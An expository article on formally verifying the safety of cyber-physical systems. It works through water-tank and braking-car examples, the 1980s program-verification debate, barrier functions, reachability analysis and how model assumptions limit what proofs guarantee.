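# Safety proofs about physical systems and the models they assume

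## What does a proof about a physical system establish?

Software steers aircraft, brakes cars, and opens and closes valves in chemical plants. Engineers call a system in which software controls a physical process a cyber-physical system. They mostly gain confidence in such systems by testing them, but tests cover only the situations someone thought to try. In formal verification, practitioners instead describe the system mathematically and prove that no sequence of events leads to a collision, an overflow, or any other outcome the system must avoid.

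The resulting theorem is about a mathematical model, a set of equations and rules that stand in for the aircraft, its software and the air it flies through. Whether the real aircraft is safe depends on both the theorem and how closely the aircraft and the air follow the equations. Much of the difficulty in this field lies with the equations rather than the proofs, and a very small example shows why.

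### A tank that cannot overflow

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) introduces its method with the example of a water tank. The tank holds at most $m$ litres and currently contains $x$. A digital controller reads the level from a sensor, sets the net flow $f$ in litres per second (positive to fill, negative to drain), and keeps the valves fixed until its next decision. The tank, with its water and pipes, is the plant, the general word for the physical thing under control. The controller is the software that chooses $f$. The time between decisions can vary but never exceeds $\varepsilon$ seconds.

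If the controller opens the inlet wide when the tank is nearly full, the tank can overflow before the next reading. The controller therefore limits the flow to at most $(m-x)/\varepsilon$, the room left in the tank divided by the longest possible time between readings.

Mitsch and Platzer write the whole arrangement as one formula in differential dynamic logic, a formal language for hybrid systems, meaning models that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions:

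$$0 \le x \le m \,\wedge\, \varepsilon > 0 \;\rightarrow\; \Big[\big(f := *;\; ?(-1 \le f \le \tfrac{m-x}{\varepsilon});\; t := 0;\; \{x' = f,\ t' = 1 \;\&\; x \ge 0 \wedge t \le \varepsilon\}\big)^{*}\Big]\,(0 \le x \le m)$$

The starting condition, to the left of the arrow, is that the level is between empty and full and the longest wait is a positive number. The square brackets mean "after every possible run of what is inside", and here they contain one cycle of control.

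- $f := *$ gives $f$ any value whatever, and the test after the question mark throws out every run in which that value breaks the rule. (The drain can remove at most 1 litre per second, hence the $-1$. The inlet pipe has the same limit, but the proof does not need it and the formula leaves it out.)
- $t := 0$ resets a stopwatch.
- The braces let time pass. The level changes at the rate $f$, the stopwatch counts seconds, and this phase must end before the level drops below zero or the stopwatch passes $\varepsilon$.
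- The star after the round bracket repeats the cycle any number of times.

The formula to the right of the square brackets is the safety property, a statement that the system never reaches some bad state. Here it is $0 \le x \le m$.

The proof that the tank never overflows takes two lines. If a cycle starts at a level $x_0$ between 0 and $m$, then after $t \le \varepsilon$ seconds the level is

$$x_0 + f t \;\le\; x_0 + \frac{m-x_0}{\varepsilon}\,t \;\le\; x_0 + (m - x_0) = m.$$

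Every cycle that starts at or below $m$ therefore ends at or below $m$. The next cycle starts at the level where the last one ended, so by induction the level never exceeds $m$.

The other half of the safety property, that the level never falls below zero, needs no argument because the model assumes it as the condition $x \ge 0$. As a result, when the tank is empty and the controller is still set to drain it, no time can pass in the model. In a real tank, time would pass and nothing would come out, so the equation $x' = f$ is false in this case, though harmlessly.

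A machine-checkable proof like this is one kind of certificate, a mathematical object that anyone can check to confirm that a model has a safety property. Other kinds include functions that separate safe states from unsafe ones. Mitsch and Platzer check their proofs with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for differential dynamic logic.

### Fifty millilitres on the floor

For example, a tank holds $m = 10$ litres and contains $x = 9$, and the controller runs at least once every second, so $\varepsilon = 1$. The rule permits a flow of $(10 - 9)/1 = 1$ litre per second. The controller commands exactly that flow, and the tank should be full one second later.

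If the inlet valve delivers 5% more than the controller commands, the level reaches $9 + 1.05 = 10.05$ litres, and 50 millilitres overflow. The proof is still correct, but it assumes $x' = f$, and this tank fills according to $x' = 1.05f$.

Even with a perfect valve, the level also reaches 10.05 litres if the controller takes its next turn after 1.05 seconds, or if the sensor shows 9 litres when the tank contains 9.05. Each case is a model–plant mismatch, a difference between how the model describes the plant and how the plant behaves (counting the sensor and the clock as part of the plant). Mitsch and Platzer point out two mismatches in their own example. Their equation ignores the effect of the water level on the flow, which is a case of unmodelled dynamics (real behaviour that the model leaves out). It also ignores irregular flow in the pipes, which is a disturbance (an outside influence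 that the controller does not choose).

Some parts of the formula allow more variation than others. The proof covers any flow up to the limit, however the controller chooses it, and the wait may differ on every cycle. The equation $x' = f$ allows no variation, so a valve that is off by even a tenth of a percent falsifies it. The model doesn't have to match the real tank perfectly, but the tank's behaviour must be among the behaviours the model allows. If a perfect match were required, two remarks by Mitsch and Platzer would together mean that no safety proof ever applies to anything. They write that any model one could possibly build deviates from the real world, and that where the real system does not fit the model "all bets are off". A model can be rewritten to allow more behaviours. This one, for example, could be rewritten to permit a faulty valve, but it would then need a stricter rule.

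The fault is also easy to miss. With 5 litres in the tank and a command of 1 litre per second, the faulty valve leaves the tank with 6.05 litres instead of 6, and it doesn't overflow. The tank overflows only if the controller uses more than about 95% of the flow that the rule permits. With a pipe of this size, that can happen only when little more than a litre of room is left. A cautious controller might run for months on the faulty valve without an overflow.

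### From the model to the tank

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, put the relation between proof and plant into general form. They distinguish an abstract guarantee $\hat{G}$, which is a property of a model, from an operational guarantee $G$, which is a falsifiable statement about a real system in its real surroundings. Between them stands an assumption $A$, a condition on the model and the real system taken together. If $M$ is the model (with whatever data went into its design) and $W$ the real system with its surroundings, their formula amounts to

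$$(M \models \hat{G}) \;\wedge\; A(M, W) \;\Rightarrow\; (W \models G).$$

If the model has the property and the assumption holds, then the real system has the property too. Li and colleagues call the assumption a "bridge" between what someone has proved and what should be true of the deployed system. They also require that it be possible for an assumption to turn out either true or false. "The environment behaves reasonably" fails this requirement because no observation would count against it.

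They describe an assumption as a necessary condition for the guarantee, but in the formula it is part of a sufficient condition. When the assumption fails, the formula implies nothing about the real system. The half-full tank with the faulty valve, for example, violates $x' = f$ but stays safe. A long record without accidents is therefore weak evidence that the assumptions of a proof hold.

For the water tank, the work divides up like this:

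| Claim | What could settle it |
|---|---|
| Every run of the model keeps the level between 0 and $m$ | A proof checker |
| The water rises at the rate the controller asked for | Measuring the flow |
| The sensor shows the true level | Calibrating the sensor |
| The controller decides at least every $\varepsilon$ seconds | Analysing or timing the program on its processor |
| $m$ is the capacity of this tank | Measuring the tank |
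| Nobody else is pouring water in | Inspecting the site, and going on inspecting it |
| Overflow is the harm that matters | Human judgement |

A proof checker handles the top row very well. It confirms that each step follows from earlier steps by the rules of the logic, but it has no access to the tank. The proof above works for every value of $m$, so if a technician enters 100 for a 10-litre tank, the theorem is still valid, but it describes a tank ten times the size.

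The bottom row deserves a little more suspicion than it usually gets. A controller that drains the tank at every opportunity and never refills it satisfies $0 \le x \le m$ forever, so it is provably safe even though it is useless as a water supply.

Engineers can prove some of the assumptions behind a safety proof. For example, they can model the valve and its motor and prove that the flow stays within some band around the commanded flow. That proof has its own assumptions, such as those about the supply pressure or wear in the motor.

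### The moon over Thule

The gap between a theorem and the thing it describes set off a long, bad-tempered argument in computer science about proofs of programs. Such proofs are nearly as old as programs. In *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, McCarthy (1989) credits both Alan Turing and John von Neumann with early ones and dates Turing's to 1948. By the 1980s the US Defense Department was spending millions of dollars on program verification, and some people hoped to apply it to nuclear defence software.

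Brian Cantwell Smith, a researcher at Xerox and Stanford, thought the hope was mistaken and explained why at a 1985 symposium on unintentional nuclear war. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) begins with a false alarm. On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, indicated that a large contingent of Soviet missiles was heading for the United States. The people assessing the threat did not believe it, because the system was new, international tension was fairly low, and Khrushchev was in New York. The radar had detected the moon, which had just risen and was reflecting the signals back.

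Smith argues that a proof of correctness would not have prevented the failure at Thule. Such a proof shows that a program meets its specification, a formal description of what the program should do. The people who write the specification work from the same picture of the world as the programmers, and at Thule that picture left out the moon. Logicians have a precise theory of how a program relates to the model, but Smith argues that there is no theory of how the model relates to the world, and that systems commonly fail because of a mismatch between those two. Simulation does not help, because it relies on the model too.

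He proposed that computer scientists stop using the word "correctness", which he placed "somewhere between misleading and immoral", and speak instead of "relative consistency" between two formal descriptions. In one of his examples, someone specifies a program that takes a number $C$ and returns $A$ and $B$ with $A \times B = C$, and proves that the program does so. Given 14, the program returns 1 and 14. The programmer changes the specification to exclude 1, and a new version, also provably correct, can return $-1$ and $-14$.

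Smith saw some value in such proofs. Trying to construct one forces people to spell out the model, and he observed that the attempt reveals many bugs. But he considered a proof "at best added insurance" and ranked it below experience with the program in the setting where it is used.

Smith put the state of the art at programs of a few hundred lines, which is out of date now that researchers have verified a whole operating-system kernel, but his point about the moon does not depend on the size of the program. In a reply, Peter Ladkin called Smith's conclusion drastic and traced it to the premise that people always build computer systems from a model of the problem. That premise is open to doubt for software in general, but it hardly matters here, because a safety proof about a tank or an aircraft has to contain a model of it, however the engineers arrived at their design.

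### Fetzer and his critics

The philosopher James Fetzer (1988) went further in *Program Verification: The Very Idea*, arguing that deduction alone can guarantee nothing about a program running on a machine, because the running program is a causal process in the physical world. He accepted that one can prove things about algorithms, which are logical structures. But he held that the success of verification as a completely reliable method was "not even a theoretical possibility".

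This is based on his distinction between absolute and relative verification. Absolute verification is conclusive, like a proof in geometry, and applies only to abstract things. Relative verification applies to physical systems and is never conclusive, because it rests on premises that only experience can support. For the tank, the two-line proof is an absolute verification of the formula. Any statement about the actual water is relative to $x' = f$, which no one can derive by reasoning alone.

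In *Editorial Process Verification* (1989), Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and seven colleagues called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and accused him of attacking a goal that nobody in the field held. Fetzer answered that C. A. R. Hoare, one of the field's founders, did hold it. Hoare had written in 1969 that one could in principle deduce, from a program's text alone, its properties and the consequences of "executing it in any given environment".

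More useful replies examined the argument in detail. The logician Jon Barwise reports two of them in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, a survey of the quarrel from September 1989. William Bevier, Michael Smith and William Young conceded that a physical logic gate does not always behave like the Boolean function it implements. But they thought the difference was small enough to ignore, and added that anyone who denied the connection between the gate and the function would have to deny physical science as well. On their view, verification is a science that makes highly accurate predictions and does not aim for certainty. John Dobson and Brian Randell blamed both sides, saying that the verifiers had oversold their work and that Fetzer had mistaken evidence that a program will run correctly for an explanation of why it does.

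Barwise thought many of the disputants had committed what he called the Fallacy of Identification, which is to confuse a mathematical model with the thing it models. Theorems about computers are theorems about models of computers. They apply to the machine if the model fits it, and usually no one can prove that it does. Barwise thought Fetzer was right about this, but that the same limit applies to all applied mathematics, including the mathematics of bridges and satellites, and no one gives up applied mathematics because of it.

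Even Hoare's sentence had this problem. Barwise had quoted it without the words "in any given environment", and the mathematician Richard Dudley wrote in to complain. Barwise replied that the missing words did not settle the matter, because "environment" might mean the machine's physical surroundings or a mathematical description of them. Dudley had also found a passage in which Hoare declared that computers are mathematical machines and programs are mathematical expressions, then admitted that "all the actual evidence is against" these principles.

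One step in Barwise's defence does not carry over well to safety. He argues that if the axioms are close to the truth and the world is "continuous enough", the conclusions will be close to the truth as well. This holds for the tank's water level, where a 5% error in the flow shifts the level by half a percent, from 10 litres to 10.05. But "the tank does not overflow" is either true or false, and that half a percent is enough to make it false. An efficient controller tends to work close to the limits that safety properties set.

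By 1990 the two sides had come closer to each other than their tone suggests. In *Some Issues Lying Beneath a Recent Exchange of Views*, a post to an online discussion group, Fetzer listed the possible positions. He rejected the views that proofs can guarantee performance absolutely and that they should be the main method of assessing software. He had "no doubt" that they should be one method among several. Charlie Martin, his opponent in the exchange, found effectively nothing in the list to disagree with. Elsewhere Fetzer insisted that he had always accepted program verification as a branch of applied mathematics.

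Ralph Johnson, of the University of Illinois, objected in the same thread that nothing gives an absolute guarantee, least of all testing, so calling proofs "inconclusive" is not very informative. He gave an example where he thought proof was clearly better than testing, a radiation machine that had killed patients. If the one routine that turns on the power included a check, he argued, the programmer would know that the software never requests a fatal amount. Nancy Leveson, an expert witness in two lawsuits over the machine, the Therac-25, corrected him. The machine had released the correct radiation, but the filter that should have reduced it before it reached the patient was not in place. Johnson's property could therefore have been proved true without helping the patients. Leveson attributed the accidents to bad programming, so a proof might still have caught the fault if the model had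 included the filter. She had been one of the ten signatories against Fetzer. In a later column quoted by the blogger egdaylight, she wrote that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models", which is almost exactly Smith's position.

Writers still occasionally return to this dispute. Hähnle (2022), in *Program and Code*, distinguishes the program as a mathematical object from the code, and adds that even the mathematical object has a context of application that limits what its meaning covers. Lawrence Paulson, who wrote against Fetzer in 1989, argues in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (2025) that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who thinks verification makes testing unnecessary. He asked Gerwin Klein what is left to test in seL4, the verified operating-system kernel. Klein's answer included code that the proof assumes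 is correct, timing and performance, and whether the kernel's interface is the one its designers intended. Paulson thinks the evidence suggests that people do not find bugs in verified code. The bugs that researchers found in the verified C compiler CompCert were in the parts that nobody had verified.

That is a good record, and computers are a favourable case. Barwise noted that models of computers are better than most models because people built the machines and know how they work. He distinguished a harder task, computer system correctness, which means showing that the machine does its intended job among its users and surroundings. He wrote that modelling the computer, or even the solar system, is "a piece of cake" by comparison. A chip maker designs gates to behave like Boolean functions and discards the chips that do not. A proof about an aircraft, by contrast, needs equations for the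 wind and for the pilot of the other plane, neither of which was designed to fit an equation.

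## How are the certificates made, and where do the assumptions enter?

The water tank has a two-line proof because its level changes at a constant rate between readings. Most physical systems change in more complicated ways, and engineers have three main methods of certifying them: proving an invariant, finding a barrier function, and computing the states the system can reach. A car braking in front of a wall is simple enough to certify by all three methods.

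The car is $d$ metres from the wall and approaches it at $v$ metres per second. In the model,

$$d' = -v, \qquad v' = -a,$$

where $a$ is the braking rate. The controller chooses $a$ (a negative value means accelerating), up to a maximum of $b$, the hardest braking the car can manage. The safety property is $d \ge 0$.

Under full braking the car stops after $v/b$ seconds. Its average speed over that time is $v/2$, so it covers $v^2/(2b)$ metres. The function

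$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

is therefore the room that would remain if the car braked fully from now on. At 20 m/s (72 km/h) with $b = 8$ m/s², the stopping distance is $400/16 = 25$ metres. If the wall is further away than that, $h$ is positive and the car can still stop. If the wall is nearer, $h$ is negative and it is too late.

### Proof by invariant

Suppose the controller either accelerates at a fixed rate $A$ or brakes fully, and decides again at least every $\varepsilon$ seconds. In differential dynamic logic, one way to write this is

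$$\Big(\big((?G;\ a := -A) \,\cup\, a := b\big);\; t := 0;\; \{d' = -v,\ v' = -a,\ t' = 1 \;\&\; v \ge 0 \wedge t \le \varepsilon\}\Big)^{*}$$

The symbol $\cup$ means that the controller does one thing or the other, and a proof has to cover both. $G$ is the condition under which the controller may accelerate. The condition $v \ge 0$ is there because a braking car stops and does not roll backwards.

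The loop can run any number of times, so nobody can check its runs one by one. The standard method is to find an invariant, a condition that every cycle preserves. The safety property $d \ge 0$ is not an invariant, since a car one metre from the wall at 20 m/s satisfies it and is about to violate it. The condition $h \ge 0$ works, and the proof then has three parts, which *The KeYmaera X Proof IDE* (2017) labels the base case, the use case and the induction step:

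- The car starts with $h \ge 0$.
- Whenever $h \ge 0$, also $d \ge 0$. (This is immediate, because $v^2/(2b)$ is never negative.)
- If $h \ge 0$ when a cycle begins, then $h \ge 0$ for as long as the cycle lasts.

The induction step is the one that needs physics. The rate at which $h$ changes is

$$h' = d' - \frac{v\,v'}{b} = -v + \frac{v\,a}{b} = v\left(\frac{a}{b} - 1\right).$$

Under full braking $a = b$, so $h' = 0$ and $h$ stays constant. If the controller accelerates instead, $h$ falls, and $G$ has to make sure that it doesn't fall below zero before the next decision. After $\varepsilon$ seconds the car is going at $v + A\varepsilon$ and has covered $v\varepsilon + A\varepsilon^2/2$ metres, so the condition is

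$$G:\quad d \;\ge\; v\varepsilon + \frac{A\varepsilon^2}{2} + \frac{(v + A\varepsilon)^2}{2b}.$$

With $A = 2$ m/s² and ten decisions a second, a car at 20 m/s may accelerate only if the wall is at least 27.5 metres away. That is 2.5 metres more than the stopping distance, and most of the extra is how far the car travels before its next decision.

The braking half of this proof uses only the direction in which $h$ is changing, so it doesn't require solving the differential equation. Logicians call an invariant proved this way a differential invariant. Platzer and Tan (2019), in *Differential Equation Invariance Axiomatization*, compare the method to reasoning about a program loop by studying its body, without unrolling every iteration. Avoiding the solution saves a great deal of work because solutions of differential equations are often far more complicated than the equations.

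A positive quantity that decays according to $x' = -x$ never reaches zero, but it is always falling, so its direction of movement alone does not show that it stays positive. The proof adds a second quantity $y$ with $y' = y/2$. The product $xy^2$ then has derivative $-xy^2 + xy^2 = 0$. If the product starts at 1, it stays at 1, so $x$ can never be zero or negative. Platzer and Tan call $y$ a differential ghost. They proved that with ghosts and a few other axioms, the logic can reduce every question about a very broad class of invariants to a question of arithmetic, though finding the invariant remains hard.

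The theorem prover KeYmaera X carries out such proofs by taking the program apart. A claim about $\alpha \cup \beta$ becomes one claim about $\alpha$ and another about $\beta$, a claim about a differential equation becomes a claim about derivatives, and so on until only inequalities between real numbers are left. If these contain nothing worse than polynomials, an algorithm called quantifier elimination can always decide them, at least in principle. Once sines and cosines appear, no algorithm can decide them all. Engineers still use the method in this form. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) models a vehicle that follows waypoints as a loop of one control step and one stretch of continuous motion, and proves its properties in KeYmaera X. (Autoware is open-source software for self-driving vehicles.)

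The physics of braking enters the car's proof when the prover replaces $d'$ with $-v$ and $v'$ with $-a$, as the model specifies, with $a$ equal to $b$ under full braking. The base case also depends on the real car, because someone has to make sure it starts with enough room.

### Barrier functions

Control engineers arrived at nearly the same idea from the study of stability. In 1892 the mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov showed how to prove that a system stays near its resting point without solving its equations. One finds a function $V$ that acts like energy. For a system $x' = f(x)$ that rests at $x = 0$, the conditions are

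$$V(0) = 0, \qquad V(x) > 0 \ \text{ for } x \ne 0, \qquad \nabla V(x) \cdot f(x) \le 0.$$

The expression $\nabla V \cdot f$ is the rate at which $V$ changes as the state moves. Since $V$ never increases, a state that starts near the bottom of the bowl cannot leave it.

For safety the resting point doesn't matter, and it is enough that the state never crosses a certain line. In 2004 Prajna and Jadbabaie, in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, introduced a function whose zero level separates the unsafe region from every trajectory that starts in a given set. In its simplest form, and with the sign that suits the car, the conditions are

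$$h(x) \ge 0 \ \text{ on the starting states}, \qquad h(x) < 0 \ \text{ on the unsafe states}, \qquad \nabla h(x) \cdot f(x) \ge 0 \ \text{ everywhere}.$$

The car's $h$, the same function as before, meets all three under full braking, and the inequality on its derivative is checked by the same calculation. The practical difference is in how people find $h$. When the dynamics are polynomials, they can write $h$ as a polynomial with unknown coefficients and have a computer search for values that turn each inequality into a sum of squares, which cannot be negative. This avoids computing which states the system can reach, an advantage that *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* stresses. The search can fail even for a safe system if no function of a manageable form separates the states the system visits from the ones it must avoid.

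The model enters a barrier function through $f$, and for the car that means through $b$. Suppose the road is wet and the brakes deliver only 6 m/s² when the model assumes 8. The car is doing 20 m/s, and the controller starts to brake fully when $h$ reaches zero, 25 metres from the wall. According to the model $h$ now stays at zero. On the real road,

$$h' = v\left(\frac{6}{8} - 1\right) = -\frac{v}{4},$$

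so at first $h$ drops by 5 metres every second. Each metre of braking takes $2 \times 6 = 12$ off the square of the speed, and when the car reaches the wall

$$v^2 = 400 - 12 \times 25 = 100.$$

It hits the wall at 10 m/s, or 36 km/h. To stop it would have needed 33.3 metres.

If the error goes the other way and the real brakes are better than $b$, then $h$ rises during braking and the car stops short of the wall. The proof therefore needs $b$ only as a lower bound on the real braking rate, which is much easier to establish than an exact value. However, a lower $b$ means the controller has to start braking farther from the wall, at 40 metres for $b = 5$.

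### Control barrier functions

So far $h$ has certified one way of driving, which is to brake as hard as possible. Engineers would rather have a certificate that leaves the controller alone until there is danger. A control barrier function does this by asking only that some permitted command keeps the system safe. For a system $x' = f(x) + g(x)u$, where the command $u$ must come from a set $U$ of commands that the machinery can carry out, the condition is

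$$\sup_{u \in U}\big[\nabla h(x) \cdot f(x) + \nabla h(x) \cdot g(x)\,u\big] \;\ge\; -\alpha(h(x)).$$

Here $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$, often $\alpha(h) = \gamma h$ for some positive number $\gamma$. The left side is the highest rate of change of $h$ that any permitted command can achieve. $h$ may fall quickly far from the boundary, only slowly near it, and not at all on it.

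For the car, the inequality for an individual command is $a \ge b\,(1 - \gamma h / v)$. With $\gamma = 1$ per second and a speed of 20 m/s, it requires no braking when the wall is 45 metres away, at least 4 m/s² at 35 metres, and the full 8 m/s² at 25 metres. A program called a safety filter can sit between the main controller and the brakes, let through any command that satisfies the inequality, and replace any other with the nearest one that does. The main controller can then be anything, including an unverified neural network.

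This has made control barrier functions popular in robotics, but researchers have not always used them carefully. In *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, a critical review, Kim (2026) accepts the mathematics but complains that people invoke the theorem without checking its hypotheses. Kim parodies this with a theorem that assumes there is a controller that keeps the system inside the safe set, then concludes that the system under that controller is safe, which is true by definition. To show how little this theorem establishes, Kim uses it to conclude that an object is safe when it is right at a wall and moving towards it at the speed of light, with a maximum acceleration of 1 m/s².

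Kim finds the same logic in work that picks a function $h$ from the geometry of the obstacles and simply calls it a control barrier function. $h$ is only a candidate until someone verifies the inequality above at every state in the claimed safe set. For the car, the obvious candidate is the distance $d$. Its derivative is $-v$, which does not contain the braking rate, so the inequality does not constrain the braking. No controller can keep every car with $d \ge 0$ from hitting the wall, because some are too close and too fast to stop. The largest set in which a controller can keep the car is $d \ge v^2/(2b)$, and Kim derives the same condition for the object and the wall.

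Even with a well-chosen $h$, the review lists three assumptions that often go unexamined.

The filter has to find a permitted command at every future moment, usually by solving a small optimisation problem many times a second. A problem that has a solution now may not have one later. If there is no solution at some instant, the controller has no output and the theorem no longer applies.

The theorem also requires that a small change in the state produce at most a proportionate change in the command. Otherwise the differential equation may have no solution, or several. Optimisation solvers can violate this requirement when one constraint replaces another as the binding one, or because their answers are only accurate to within a numerical tolerance.

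Finally, the limits in $U$ must match those of the real system. If $U$ includes braking as strong as necessary, almost any candidate passes.

Kim also criticises experiments that could not have failed. Many papers state a theorem for general systems and then test it on a robot that they model as moving at whatever velocity the controller commands. Such a robot has no momentum, so it can always avoid stationary obstacles by stopping, and a run without collisions is not evidence that the barrier function works. Kim ran 100 simulated trials per setting, each with ten randomly placed round obstacles. Robots without momentum never collided, whether they used a barrier function or a naive rule that only checked whether the next step was free. When Kim gave the robot momentum and limited its acceleration, the naive rule led to collisions in 87% to 93% of trials. The barrier function prevented all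 collisions when Kim tuned it cautiously, but with more aggressive tuning the robot collided in up to 82% of trials, and the optimisation problem had no solution in up to 8%. Kim notes that the runs without collisions do not prove that the cautious tuning is valid.

A further simulation put robots into crowds of moving obstacles. With 20 obstacles, a robot that had learned to navigate by trial and error collided in 19.4% of 500 episodes. Penalising it during training whenever it broke the barrier inequality reduced this to 15.6%, and adding a safety filter as well reduced it to 9.8%. The barrier functions helped, but about one run in ten still ended in a collision, which most readers would not consider a safety guarantee.

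Later work has begun to turn these complaints into tests. *On the Degree of Safety* (2026) distinguishes a safe set that no controller can keep the system inside, for which every candidate will fail, from one that some controller can, where the fault is a badly chosen $h$ or $\alpha$ and can be repaired. In *Feasibility of Simultaneous Input-Output Constraints for Tracking*, Yoon, Hussain and Annaswamy (2026) derive exact conditions under which the filter always has a solution, for a class of linear systems. Where these conditions fail for every choice of parameters, they propose relaxing the limit on the input, which on a real machine may mean buying a bigger motor.

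Given the equations and the limits, a reader can check most of Kim's list with pencil and paper. These checks don't test whether the equations are accurate, and the review treats the dynamics as fixed properties of the plant, "up to modeling error". A controller for the car with $b = 8$ can pass every check on the list and still hit the wall at 36 km/h in the rain.

### Reachable sets and what no algorithm can decide

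A more direct way to show that a system stays out of trouble is to compute everywhere it can go. Althoff, Frehse and Girard (2021), in *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis*, define the reachable set at time $t$ as

$$\text{Reach}_t(X_0) = \{\, \xi(t, x_0, w) \mid x_0 \in X_0,\ w(s) \in W \text{ for all } s \in [0,t] \,\},$$

where $\xi(t, x_0, w)$ is the state that the model arrives at after time $t$ if it starts at $x_0$ and experiences the disturbance $w$. The sets $X_0$ and $W$ contain all the starting states and disturbances under consideration. If none of the reachable sets contains an unsafe state, the model is safe.

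No algorithm can compute reachable sets exactly for hybrid systems in general. An algorithm can decide which states a timed automaton reaches, where a timed automaton is a finite machine with clocks that all run at the same speed. *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1998) showed that this becomes impossible if the machine also has a single stopwatch, a clock it can pause and restart.

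Their proof uses two-counter machines, which are programs with two whole-number counters that they can raise, lower and compare with zero. These programs can compute anything that a computer can. Alan Turing's work implies that no algorithm can tell, for every such program, whether it ever halts. Henzinger and colleagues showed how to turn any such program into an automaton with a stopwatch that reaches a particular state if and only if the program halts. An algorithm that decided reachability for these automata would therefore decide halting too.

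They also found a fairly large class for which the question is decidable. In this class, each variable changes at a rate within fixed bounds, such as a water level that rises by 1 to 3 cm per second. Whenever the bounds change, however, the variable must jump to a new value that does not depend on the old one. A tank's water level does not jump when someone closes a valve, so even very simple tanks can fall outside the class.

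Undecidability means that no method works for every system, but particular systems can still have proofs, as the braking car does. Methods that sometimes return "don't know" are also possible, and the usual one is over-approximation. The computer calculates a larger set that has a simpler shape than the exact reachable set and is certain to contain it. If the larger set contains no unsafe states, neither does the exact one. If it does contain unsafe states, the result is inconclusive, because the system may never reach them.

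For the car, boxes will do. Suppose it starts between 27 and 28 metres from the wall at a speed between 19 and 20 m/s, and brakes fully at 8 m/s². In half a second its speed drops by 4 m/s and it covers half its starting speed minus one metre. Taking the worst and best combinations each time gives:

| Time (s) | Distance to wall (m) | Speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 to 28 | 19 to 20 |
| 0.5 | 18 to 19.5 | 15 to 16 |
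| 1.0 | 11 to 13 | 11 to 12 |
| 1.5 | 6 to 8.5 | 7 to 8 |
| 2.0 | 3 to 6 | 3 to 4 |
| 2.5 | 2 to 5.4 | 0 |

Every car that starts in the first box stops at least 2 metres from the wall. The boxes contain some states that no car reaches. For example, a car that is 18 metres away at 15 m/s after half a second would have to have started at 26.5 metres. These extra states are a problem only if they accumulate until a box touches the wall. Real tools use shapes that fit more tightly, such as the many-sided bodies called zonotopes.

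Here the computer uses the model at every step, because it needs the braking rate to get from each row to the next. If the real braking rate is 6 m/s², the car that starts 27 metres from the wall at 20 m/s hits it at nearly 9 m/s, and only the top row of the table is still true.

The table ends because the car stops. Many systems never come to rest, and computers can propagate sets only over a finite time. One remedy is to go back to induction. If a system that starts anywhere in some set always returns to that set by the controller's next decision, and stays safe on the way, then it will remain safe forever.

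One can also ask a slightly easier question than whether a system is exactly safe. Platzer and Qian (2026), in *Differential Equation Inductive Robustness Axiomatization*, do this for polynomial differential equations over a bounded time. Their algorithm takes a system and a tolerance $\delta$, and either produces a proof of safety or correctly reports that the system is not safe under perturbations of size $\delta$. It avoids undecidability because it need not settle borderline cases, in which the system is safe but would not survive a perturbation. For example, a car that starts to brake at exactly 25 metres comes to rest touching the wall. Any weakening of the brakes, however slight, would cause a crash, so an engineer would lose little by not having a proof that the car is safe.

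### Working backwards from the crash

One can also start from the unsafe states and work out which earlier states lead to them. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability does this by treating safety as a game. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) presents a version in which the controller tries to keep the system away from the unsafe set while the disturbance tries to push it in. In its example, two aircraft must stay five miles apart, and the other pilot is treated as the disturbance.

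Let $g(x)$ be a function that is positive at safe states and zero or negative at unsafe ones. For the car, $g$ can be the distance $d$. The value $V(x, \tau)$ is the lowest that $g$ gets within the next $\tau$ seconds if both players play as well as possible. States where $V \le 0$ are lost, in the sense that the disturbance can force a failure whatever the controller does. The value function solves a partial differential equation, and the plant comes into it through a term called the Hamiltonian,

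$$H(x, p) = \max_{u}\, \min_{w}\; p \cdot f(x, u, w), \qquad p = \nabla V,$$

which is the rate at which $V$ changes with the state when the controller picks the best command $u$ and the disturbance the worst $w$. The solution also supplies a controller, since the maximising $u$ is the command to give.

For the car there is no disturbance, the best command is to brake fully, and the lowest value that $d$ reaches (given enough time to stop) is $d - v^2/(2b)$, which is $h$ again. Solving the game gives this function by calculation, whereas the other two methods need a person to guess it or a computer to search for it. It also gives the largest possible safe set.

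The drawback is computing time. The usual solvers store $V$ on a grid. With 100 points along each axis, the grid has ten thousand points for the car but a trillion for a system with six variables. *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (2026) puts the practical limit at fewer than six dimensions.

Neural networks get past this limit by learning an approximation to $V$, and *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) reports accurate results on test problems with up to 80 dimensions. But an approximate value function is not yet a certificate. In *ConDR*, Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026) point out that the usual training penalises errors in both directions equally, so the network can label an unsafe state safe about as easily as it can label a safe state unsafe. They changed the training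 to favour errors on the cautious side, and in tests on four systems, the largest a 13-dimensional quadrotor, their network mislabelled fewer unsafe states than its competitors. Turning such a network into a proof requires a bound on how badly it violates the equation anywhere in the state space. Training and testing cover only finitely many points, and Givens and colleagues acknowledge that a bound from samples can only be probabilistic.

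### Trusting the tools

Anyone who relies on a certificate relies on the software that produced or checked it, as well as on the model. KeYmaera X limits this dependence with a small-kernel architecture, described in *The KeYmaera X Theorem Prover* (Mitsch, 2018). Large, complicated programs search for the proof, but only a small core can accept it, so a bug in the search can waste time without producing a false theorem. This precaution is reasonable because, as *Chemical Case Studies in KeYmaera X* (2022) reports, many of the proof techniques in use today had predecessors that turned out to be unsound.

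The arithmetic at the end of a proof is a weaker spot. Quantifier elimination is too complicated to fit in a small core, and the Autoware proofs rely on the Wolfram Engine, a commercial product, for it. If that program wrongly reports that an inequality always holds, KeYmaera X will accept the result.

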